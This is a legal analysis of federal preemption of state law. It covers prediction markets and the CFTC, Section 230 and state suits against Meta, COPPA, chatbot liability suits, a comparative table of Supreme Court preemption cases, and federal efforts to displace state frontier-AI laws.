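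A narrow exception covers subjects on which Congress has replaced state claims with a federal one. For example, the Supreme Court held in 2003 that a claim that a national bank charged excessive interest arises under federal law, however the customer words it. Private plaintiffs also have less control than states over which court hears their case, because a company can often move a large private lawsuit to federal court if the two sides come from different states.

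The company can still raise its preemption defence in state court, because the Supremacy Clause binds state judges too. But it loses its choice of forum, and after the state appeals courts only the U.S. Supreme Court can review the result. An attorney general who expects an AI company to argue preemption therefore has a reason to sue under state law before the company sues in federal court.

In March 2026 Arizona's attorney general filed criminal charges against Kalshi. Federal judges usually refuse to interrupt a state prosecution that is under way, but in May one barred Arizona from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. Offering illegal sports bets is also a crime in New Jersey, with fines of up to $100,000, and the Third Circuit treated the threat of penalties there as a reason to protect Kalshi in advance.

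### The CFTC joins the fight

The CFTC now backs the exchanges. In a brief in the Ohio case, it argued that sports contracts are swaps and that states cannot apply their gambling laws to them, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law*. But when it adopted Rule 40.11 in 2011, it said its ban on gaming contracts was consistent with Congress's aim to "prevent gambling through the futures markets". The judges in the Nevada case gave the agency's new interpretation no deference.

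The CFTC has also sued states. *Where The Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (ElHachem, 2026) reports that the CFTC and the Justice Department had won their first preliminary injunction by mid-May. The CFTC has since sued Louisiana over a shutdown of prediction markets, according to The Defiant. These suits spare companies the cost of fighting every state alone and let the agency choose when and where to sue. They do not strengthen the argument about what a swap is, because a court has to apply the same definition whoever brings the case.

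The CFTC's power to write rules may matter more. In March 2026 it invited comments on prediction markets, including on what counts as "gaming", and it later proposed to revise Rule 40.11. The rule's existing ban on gaming contracts applies until the CFTC finishes. If it removes the ban, states will lose one of their two main arguments from the Nevada case, and Lee may reconsider his position. He observed that Congress let the CFTC choose whether to ban gaming contracts, which suggests that some of them could be lawful swaps. He did not need to decide whether they could be while Rule 40.11 was in force.

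A new rule could not by itself make a sports bet a swap. Congress let the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission "further define" "swap", and the CFTC might argue that this lets it include sports contracts. But after *Loper Bright*, courts need not defer to that reading, and a judge who applies the major questions doctrine would want clearer words from Congress.

### Waiting for the Supreme Court

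Kalshi's legal position at the start of December 2026 varies by state. It has an injunction against New Jersey, while Nevada, Ohio, Tennessee and Maryland have won on appeal. Kalshi still has the injunction it won against Arizona in May, but the state has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Nevada ruling now favours Arizona. In July a judge refused to protect Kalshi from enforcement by New York, and the company says that a proposed order there could shut its exchange.

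Petitions asking the Supreme Court to settle the question are pending. The split among appeals courts makes the justices more likely to take a case. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have filed a brief supporting Nevada.

If the justices hold that sports contracts are not swaps, the states will win without a ruling on how much state law "exclusive jurisdiction" displaces, which is the question that matters most for other industries. If the justices hold that the contracts are swaps, they will have to decide whether Congress can displace a traditional state power by giving an agency exclusive jurisdiction without mentioning state law. Nelson and Porter thought it could, but Gibbons and Gregory did not think Congress had done so here.

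## Online services: federal safe harbors and state child-safety suits

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and no agency examines, licenses or registers the services first. Kalshi, by contrast, went through a nine-month federal review before it could claim any protection from state gambling law.

For about 25 years this defence ended most such suits early. States and families have since learned to sue over a company's own conduct, such as designing an unsafe app or lying about its safety. In 2026 these suits led to more than $40 billion in judgments against and settlements with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, though appeals may reduce that sum.

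### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because Prodigy had removed other offensive posts. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress wanted companies to be able to moderate without this risk, so it barred anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

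The defence depends on the kind of claim, not on how the company behaves, so a site that answers every complaint within an hour has the same protection as one that ignores them all.

Section 230 also lets states enforce any law that is consistent with it, but "no liability may be imposed" under a state law that is not. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), called this bar on liability "simply a preemption provision". Congress exempted federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and some sex-trafficking cases from Section 230, but not state tort or consumer protection law.

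The Fourth Circuit read these words broadly in *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone anonymously posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with slogans mocking the attack, and told buyers to ring Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with it, received death threats and, at the worst point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first message after he complained, but others appeared. He sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly and failing to screen for new ones.

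Zeran argued that AOL was more like a bookshop than a publisher. A bookshop can be liable for a defamatory book once it knows what the book contains, and AOL knew about the messages after his call. The judges rejected the comparison and treated AOL as a publisher (MTSU's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, a university reference page). They feared that services facing liability for each message might "severely restrict the number and type of messages posted", according to EFF's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, a summary by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

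This is a good argument against making a service liable once it receives a complaint, because anyone could then get a lawful post removed by objecting to it. But the ruling left Zeran with nobody to sue, since he said AOL's records were too poor to identify who had posted the messages. Most other courts followed *Zeran*. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case about Section 230, *Gonzalez v. Google*, but decided it without interpreting the section.

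### Suing over the product: *Lemmon*

In 2017 three young men, aged 17 to 20, died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat to record their speed with a filter that displayed it over a photo or video. Many users believed, wrongly, that Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. The parents of two of the victims sued Snap, the app's owner, for negligent design.

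A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The court reasoned that Snap could have done what the parents' claim required by removing the filter, without reading, changing or deleting anything its users posted. The claim therefore treated Snap as the maker of a product. Snap had also built the filter itself.

The test is harder to apply when a product's main purpose is to show users other people's posts. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits over social media addiction, ruled on the claims feature by feature. She let plaintiffs sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the lack of default time limits, because these concerned how the companies published users'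 posts.

### The cases against Meta

| Case | Main allegation | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Meta misled users about safety and created a public nuisance | $375 million in March and $567 million in August |
| A young woman in Los Angeles | Meta and YouTube were negligent | $3 million in March |
| 29 states in federal court | Meta designed addictive features and hid the harm | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion in August, covering 47 states |
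| New Mexico, privacy | Meta deceived Facebook users | $25 billion in October |

New Mexico sued Meta over child safety under a 1970 consumer protection law. On 24 March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta was a public nuisance, meaning it harmed the community at large, and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*, 2026). He also told Meta to improve its age checks, cap young people's time on its platforms and limit how its chatbots deal with children. The two awards total $942 million, and Meta will appeal, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

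The Los Angeles award, reported in Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), was much smaller but tested the design theory in front of a jury. In June Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Varona, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The argument has some force, because Instagram would not be addictive without that content. But a casino would not be addictive without its customers' money either, and it still has a part in designing its slot machines.

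The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had already rejected Meta's Section 230 defence on 10 April, in the state's own suit. The court reasoned that the alleged harm came from Instagram's design, not from the information published on it, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

The federal case brought by 29 states went to trial in Oakland in August, starting with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and ended within about a week. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and stronger age checks. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the sum as "up to" $17.1 billion. Meta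 will pay it over the next decade, according to Hong's *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement* (2026). That is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The states may have gained more by settling than they could have won at judgment. Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 barred the private plaintiffs' claims about missing time limits, but Meta accepted time limits in the settlement.

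New Mexico's $25 billion award against Meta was based on false statements the company made to the public. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports 26 wilful lies, on subjects including data privacy, hate speech and an investigation of outside app developers. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported the sum on 21 October. The award was larger than the amount 47 states accepted to settle their claims over children.

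Suing over a company's own statements does not always avoid Section 230, however. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a suit alleging that Google advertised its app store as safe although scammers were selling fake investment apps there. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claims, but let the plaintiffs try again. The advertisement was Google's own, but it was allegedly false because of other people's apps. A state is more likely to avoid Section 230 if it can show that the company lied about its own conduct, such as its test results or how it handles complaints.

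### A defence at trial or protection from being sued

Meta and TikTok tried to stop the federal suits by appealing before trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeals, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case must therefore normally wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. According to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026), the ruling let more than 3,000 lawsuits go forward. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges did not decide whether the trial judge had drawn the line between design and content correctly.

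Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that early dismissal was the most valuable part of section 230. He says that if every case could go to trial, websites would delete lawful posts to avoid the cost, even if they would have won. He quotes an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion that warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". He also notes that Congress added the words "No cause of action may be brought" to the clause on state law, and cites the historian Jeff Kosseff's view that it did so to prevent litigation. EFF called the result "absurd".

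Nguyen thought those words might cover suits for court orders, while "liability" covered damages. She noted that Congress says so expressly when it wants to stop a lawsuit altogether, as in a statute that makes suppliers of emergency medical products "immune from suit and liability". Her comparison is persuasive on the text, but Masnick's practical argument is stronger for small websites, which can't pay for years of litigation as Meta can.

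The same choice would matter in a federal AI statute. If Congress gave developers a defence to liability, a state attorney general could still use the lawsuit to obtain internal documents while the parties argued over the defence. Immunity from suit could end the case before the attorney general obtained any documents.

### The children's privacy safe harbor

The 29 states also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) forbids this, and state attorneys general can enforce the federal rule in federal court.

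COPPA has a safe harbor that requires more of a company than Section 230 does. An industry group or other private body writes privacy guidelines and submits them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. After public comment, the FTC may approve the guidelines if they protect children at least as well as its own rule. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the rule.

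The FTC therefore reviews the programme, which reviews the company at least once a year. Companies pay the programmes that check them, so a programme has a reason to be lenient. One programme, Aristotle, withdrew in 2021 after FTC staff raised concerns about how well it monitored its members. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to make programmes publish their member lists and report more to the agency.

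Congress expected companies to use the safe harbor against states. COPPA lets a safe harbor programme ask to file a brief when a company relies on the programme's guidelines as a defence to a state's suit. The Act also bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same activities under federal law.

The Ninth Circuit interpreted that clause in *Jones v. Google* (2023). Children and their parents alleged that Google had tracked what the children watched on YouTube, without parental consent, to show them targeted advertisements. COPPA gives families no right to sue, so they sued under several states' privacy and consumer protection laws. Google argued that private suits were inconsistent with the Act because Congress had left enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

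The judges disagreed. They read "inconsistent" to cover state duties that contradict COPPA or obstruct its aims, but not ones that forbid the same conduct. The FTC had told them it took the same view. A state law did not become inconsistent by offering a remedy that Congress left out of COPPA, such as damages for families. Google agreed in 2025 to pay $30 million to settle the case.

*Jones* did not involve the safe harbor, which would probably have weakened the families' claims considerably. Suppose a game company follows an approved programme that accepts a particular method of obtaining parents' consent, and a parent sues under state law because children can easily get around it. The company would argue that following the programme counts as complying with COPPA, so the parent has no parallel claim, and that any stricter duty is inconsistent with the Act. The parent could still sue if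 the company broke the programme's own guidelines or lied about what it did with the data.

### Whether Section 230 covers chatbots

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. A company counts as a provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's developer trains the model, tunes how it answers and runs it, so the chatbot's answers look like the company's own content.

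Developers can reply that a chatbot writes only when a user asks, and builds its answers from text that other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from websites. If a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, the company could plausibly claim the same protection, but the argument is weak for a sentence that no person wrote. Section 230 also rests on the assumption that the injured person can sue the real author, as Masnick stresses in defending it. With a chatbot there may be no other author, so the protection could leave nobody responsible.

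Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez* that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected by Section 230, though his remark is not binding. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have also said that it should not cover generative AI.

The companies' other main defence, free speech, can undermine their Section 230 defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 does not protect them. A developer that claims its chatbot's answers as its own speech would be open to the same argument.

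### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued its two founders and Google. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and on the argument that the app was not a product. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed on 20 May 2025, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of the court records. She held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

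Conway's distinction resembles the one in *Lemmon* and helps states for the same reason. A claim that the company failed to check ages concerns the company's own design choice, so a court can decide it without ruling on any particular sentence the chatbot produced. A claim that the chatbot told a child something harmful is closer to the injury but raises the speech question directly.

No court has answered that question on a full record. Garcia's case and three other family suits against Character Technologies ended in a settlement, and the plaintiffs formally dropped them in October 2026. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, after serious revenue problems and suits over the deaths of minors (Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of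 25 October.

OpenAI now faces most of the new suits. Families, including a Canadian mother in June 2026, have sued it in California over suicides (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Florida sued that month under its consumer protection law, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. These states can draw on the verdicts against Meta, but they still have to prove what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. Companies can also win without Section 230. In 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law and rejected a radio host's suit over a false ChatGPT summary.

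Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to claims involving generative AI, but Congress did not pass it. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue over defective AI systems under federal law, as they would over other products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would protect developers from suits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, if the developers publish specified information about the models. Some broader federal AI proposals also include liability shields.

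In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for replacing chatbot companies' voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care. Opponents of such duties fear that developers would make chatbots refuse any conversation about suicide, including ones that might help. The *Zeran* court had a similar worry, and it has some force. It is a weaker objection to a duty to check ages or report test results honestly, because neither gives a company a reason to make its chatbot refuse these conversations.

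## What decided the cases

How closely a federal agency had examined a product explains few of these results. Honda won the airbag case even though no official had reviewed its car, and Wyeth lost even though the FDA had approved its drug label word for word. The table compares eleven disputes.

| Dispute | Federal text on state law | Federal review beforehand | Could the company act alone? | State action | Savings clause | Federal agency's side | Did state law survive? |
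|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved devices (*Riegel*) | Bars different or additional requirements | Full | Only for some warnings | Damages suit | No general one | Company | No, except parallel claims |
| Cleared devices (*Lohr*) | Same clause | Comparison with an older device | Mostly | Damages suit | No general one | Patient, through an FDA regulation | Yes |
| Brand-name drugs (*Levine*) | No clause | Full | Yes | Damages suit | Yes | Company | Yes |
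| Generic drugs (*Mensing*) | No clause | Equivalence to a brand-name drug | No | Damages suits | None in the generic-drug law | Partly the patients | No |
| Pesticides (*Monsanto*) | Bars different or additional labelling | Full | No, according to the majority | Damages suit | Covers state control of sale and use | Company | No |
| Airbags (*Geier*) | Bars state standards that are not identical | None | Yes | Damages suit | Yes | Company | No |
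| Seat belts (*Williamson*) | Same clause | None | Yes | Damages suit | Yes | Family | Yes |
| National banks (*Cuomo*) | Reserves supervision to federal regulators | Charter, then continuing supervision | Yes | Demand for records, then a threatened suit | Exception for courts | Banks | Lawsuit yes, demand for records no |
| Nuclear fuel (*Silkwood*) | No clause, but courts infer that radiation safety is closed to states | Full | Yes | Punitive damages | Covers aims other than radiation safety | Company | Yes |
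| Prediction markets (Kalshi) | "Exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps | The exchange, not each contract | Probably, by blocking users by location | Licensing demand | Covers state courts and, in part, state regulators | Company | Yes in three appeals courts, no in one |
| Online services (Section 230) | Bars treating a service as the publisher of users' posts | None | Yes | Damages suits and penalties | Covers consistent state laws | No agency in charge | Often, for claims about the company's own conduct |

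### The wording of the statute

The statute's wording predicts the results better than anything else in the table. Makers of approved devices and pesticides won because Congress had barred state requirements that differ from federal ones, and because an agency had imposed requirements on the particular product. No such clause protects brand-name drug makers, and injured patients can usually sue them.

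Small differences in wording had large effects. "Requirements" includes tort duties, but "standard" in the car statute does not. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Williamson* that this was mainly because of the savings clause in the same statute.

The wording does not explain every outcome, though. *Bates* and *Monsanto* applied the same pesticide clause and reached different results. *Levine* and *Mensing* also reached different results, although no preemption clause covered either drug.

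### Whether the agency considered the specific risk

The law professor Catherine Sharkey has long argued that courts should look at what the agency decided. Sharkey and Kenny (2024), in *FDA Leads, States Must Follow*, describe an "agency reference model", in which a court examines the agency's records to see whether it weighed the precise risk in the lawsuit. If it did, federal law blocks the state claim. If new evidence of danger has emerged since approval, the claim can proceed. This gives the manufacturer a reason to take such evidence to the agency, whose decision can then protect it from later suits.

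The model fits *Levine*, in which the FDA had paid little attention to the danger of direct injection, and *Albrecht*, which requires proof that the FDA was fully informed and refused the warning. It also matches Justice Kavanaugh's distinction between *Monsanto* and *Bates*, which rests on what the EPA had reviewed. Justice Jackson objected that, outside its account of the facts, *Bates* mentioned the missing review only once, in a passage about the presumption against preemption. She seems right about *Bates*, but seven justices have adopted Kavanaugh's reading, so lower courts will have to follow it.

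*Mensing* is the clearest exception, because the generic manufacturers won without showing that the FDA had ever considered a stronger warning. The Sprint Fidelis patients also lost, even though doctors discovered only after FDA approval how often the leads fractured. But Sharkey and Kenny propose their framework only where Congress has not settled how federal and state law interact, and Congress had settled this for devices, so the case is not really a counterexample.

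### Whether the company could act alone

Whether a company could act alone explains the drug cases well. Wyeth could strengthen its warning without permission, but the generic manufacturers could not. That question matters much less outside impossibility preemption. Honda could have fitted an airbag and still won, and Kavanaugh thought Monsanto's claim to protection would survive even if the company could have added a cancer warning by itself.

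Jackson also considered Monsanto's impossibility argument, which the majority left undecided, and gave two reasons for rejecting it. The first was that Monsanto, unlike a generic manufacturer, only had to apply to change its own label, and the EPA "shall" approve a change that complies with the Act. The second was that Monsanto could have stopped selling Roundup. *Bartlett* mostly rejected that argument but left it open for state claims that match a federal ban on misbranded products. Both arguments remain available against a company that has no express clause to rely on.

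The impossibility test perversely gives companies more protection from state lawsuits when federal rules give them less freedom to make a product safer.

### Rules, inspections and lawsuits

States often do better when they seek redress for harm than when they set rules or supervise a company in advance. New York could sue national banks but not demand their records. Courts let a jury punish Kerr-McGee for a plutonium leak, although Oklahoma could not have written its own rules for containing it. Even the judge who ruled for Kalshi in New Jersey thought federal law left room for fraud suits.

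But Congress can remove this advantage by barring state "requirements", as it did in the clauses behind *Riegel* and *Monsanto*.

The advantage also does not appear in a broad count of Supreme Court decisions. *Preemption in the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts* (Greve, Klick and colleagues, 2016) covers 135 preemption cases from the terms that began in 1986 to 2012. The Court found preemption in 55% of them, close to the "about half" that the Cato Institute reports for 1983 to 2003. The rate rose to 71% in the first eight terms under Chief Justice John Roberts, though that covers only 28 cases. Over the whole period, the study's figures work out to preemption in about 60% of tort cases and 53% of cases about state statutes and regulations.

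The gap was much wider in closely divided cases, at 79% against 44%, though those figures rest on only about 12 tort cases and 21 others. Greve and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to who the parties were. The Court found preemption in 48% of cases when a state was a party, compared with 64% when no government was. This suggests that an attorney general may fare better than an injured person who makes the same argument. The difference vanished in the early Roberts Court, which they attribute to an unusual run of immigration and trucking cases.

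These numbers describe only disputes the justices chose to hear, which tend to be difficult. They include many cases in which no company held a federal approval, and they stop before *Albrecht* and *Monsanto*.

### The cases that fit badly

Alexis Geier lost because five justices thought her suit would obstruct the Department of Transportation's plan for a mix of safety devices. Nearly every other factor favoured her. No agency had reviewed her car, Honda was free to fit an airbag, Congress had preserved common-law liability, and she sued only after she was hurt.

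Obstacle preemption makes results like this hard to predict, though the defence may have become less likely to succeed. *An Empirical Study of Obstacle Preemption in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2011) found an emerging bloc of five justices against it, consisting of Justice Thomas and the Court's liberals. Several of those justices have since left, but Justice Gorsuch now shares Thomas's view. A company without an express preemption clause to rely on would be unwise to count on winning as Honda did in *Geier*.

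*Silkwood* fits badly in the other direction, because a state penalty survived in a field closed to state regulators. The best explanation is that the justices had unusually good evidence that Congress wanted state lawsuits to continue.

### When an agency says that state law gives way

Agencies often tell courts that a state law interferes with their work. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc.* and rejected it in *Levine*. How plainly the agency had stated its view made little difference. In *Levine*, the Court gave no weight to the FDA's written declaration, which reversed the agency's earlier position. In *Geier*, the Department of Transportation had not mentioned preemption when it issued its airbag rule, but the Court still relied on the Department's view because the Department was "uniquely qualified" to understand the likely effect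 of state requirements. Its position also matched the reasons it had originally given for the rule.

The *Levine* test of thoroughness, consistency and persuasiveness comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). For 40 years courts also used a stronger rule from *Chevron* (1984), which required them to accept an agency's "permissible" reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

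This change weakens agencies most when they interpret the words that divide federal from state power. The CFTC can't make judges accept that a football bet is a "swap", and the OCC could no longer expect deference on the meaning of "visitorial powers". Turcan (2025) argues in *The Bogeyman of Environmental Regulation* that *Loper Bright* and two other recent decisions reduce agencies' power to override state law.

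*Loper Bright* has had much less effect on binding agency decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that Congress can still give an agency discretion, and that courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Durnell argued that the EPA's label procedures exceeded its authority. Kavanaugh answered that Congress had expressly told the agency to write regulations and judge labels. In July 2026 the Second Circuit gave a similar answer in a case against Johnson & Johnson about non-prescription drugs.

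Reed Smith's *Plaintiffs Go 0-2 with High-Profile Loper Bright Arguments* (2026), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, reports that every court to consider a *Loper Bright* argument in a product liability case has rejected it. Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption* also reports one of these rulings, in which a Missouri federal court in July 2025 rejected a *Loper Bright* argument against preemption under the device clause. The court noted that *Riegel* had not deferred to the FDA's reading of that clause.

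*Loper Bright* could even hurt patients. Reed Smith points out that *Lohr*, which let patients sue over lightly reviewed devices, did use *Chevron* deference, and suggests that manufacturers should attack that decision. They would face a serious obstacle, because the Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not reopening earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*.

Scholars disagree about what remains of the weaker *Skidmore* test. In *Against Deferential Skidmore*, McGinnis and Pillari (2026) argue that courts may learn from an agency's view of a statute but may not give it extra weight because the agency is expert. In *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, Jacobi and Mickel found that lower courts applying the test in the first seven months after *Loper Bright* mostly favoured agencies. This dispute may matter less for preemption than for other subjects, because an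 agency that explains how a state rule would disrupt its programme gives the court factual information, which even McGinnis and Pillari would let a judge consider.

Outcomes still correlate with the federal government's position in court. Greve and colleagues looked at briefs from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, in cases where the government was not a party. The Court found preemption in 73% of cases when the Solicitor General supported it, 72% when the Solicitor General took no position, and 22% when the Solicitor General opposed it. Government support therefore seems to add little to a company's chances, while opposition is associated with much lower chances. Some of that drop may only reflect the Solicitor General's skill at predicting the Court.

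### Should approval be a complete defence?

The best argument for a complete defence is Justice Scalia's in *Riegel*, that an expert agency sees both sides of a trade-off while a jury sees only one. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, urged the justices not to let "a single Missouri jury second-guess" the EPA, according to WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*. Kavanaugh added that one national label can help keep a national market efficient.

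Sharkey and Kenny make a less familiar argument for forbidding states to ban an FDA-approved drug, whether for safety or moral reasons. Companies run expensive clinical trials because the FDA demands them, and the results benefit everyone. If states could override the FDA's judgment, an approval and the evidence behind it would be worth less. They developed their framework in response to state restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. Congress chose the opposite rule for pesticides, which states may ban.

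The first reply is that approvals can be out of date. Wyeth asked the FDA to approve changes to its Phenergan label in 1981. In 1987 the agency suggested new warnings about the drug reaching an artery, and Wyeth sent back a revised label the next year. The FDA did not answer. In 1996 it told the company to keep the old wording on that danger, and in 1998 it approved the 1981 application. Levine lost her arm two years later. Because the agency can take 17 years to approve changes to one label, it can't be the only protection against dangers that emerge after approval.

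Companies also usually learn of those dangers first. Jackson argued that lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to look for problems and update their labels, and Justice Breyer wrote in *Levine* that state tort law can help the FDA "uncover unknown drug hazards". Kavanaugh answered that the EPA "does not sit in an information-free silo". After the World Health Organization's cancer agency reached a different view of glyphosate, the EPA commissioned several new reports on it. That is a fair answer for one of the world's most closely studied weedkillers, but it is less reassuring for an obscure product that nobody outside the company is watching.

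Thomas raised a different objection in a footnote to his *Monsanto* opinion. Heavy registration requirements favour large companies that can pay for safety studies. If approval also protected those companies from lawsuits, their advantage over smaller competitors would grow.

Sharkey's approach is a reasonable compromise because it protects a company only where the agency has weighed the risk. But it depends on the agency responding. According to The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating FDA Preemption of State Drug Regulation* (2025), she and Kenny would have states send new evidence of a drug's risks to the FDA before regulating on their own. If the FDA is as slow as it was over Phenergan, a state could wait years while people are hurt.

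None of these proposals compensates people injured before the agency acts. Kavanaugh's objection to penalising a company for using a required label is strong, but it does not follow that the injured person should bear the cost. Congress treated the two questions separately for nuclear power, pairing federal control of safety with an insurance scheme for victims.

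## Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Congress has passed no general statute on AI models, so AI developers have nothing like the medical device clause or the National Bank Act to cite against a state. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to change that through an executive order, a lawsuit and threats to withhold money. Over the same period, several members of Congress have tried to do so through bills, which have become steadily more favourable to the states.

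### The state laws at stake

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

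New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

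These three state laws are much alike. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) says all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. When supporters of a single federal rule complain about a patchwork of state laws, their complaint has more force against laws that other states might pass later.

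The state laws also have weaknesses that a federal law might fix. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, meets California's requirements with a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and the state has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and the legislature gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient, a temptation that COPPA's safe harbor programmes also face.

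Many other state laws are also at risk. Texas forbids companies to develop AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, California requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and Idaho regulates companion chatbots.

### The order of 11 December 2025

President Donald Trump signed an executive order that declared a national AI policy and gave federal agencies several tasks:

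- **Justice Department.** It had to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. The task force could argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.
- **Commerce Department.** It had to list "onerous" state AI laws and make the states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- **Federal Communications Commission (FCC).** It had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
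- **FTC.** It had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces a state law that makes an AI model alter truthful answers.

The order also required White House advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the administration published in March 2026. The administration asked Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and control over zoning and their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

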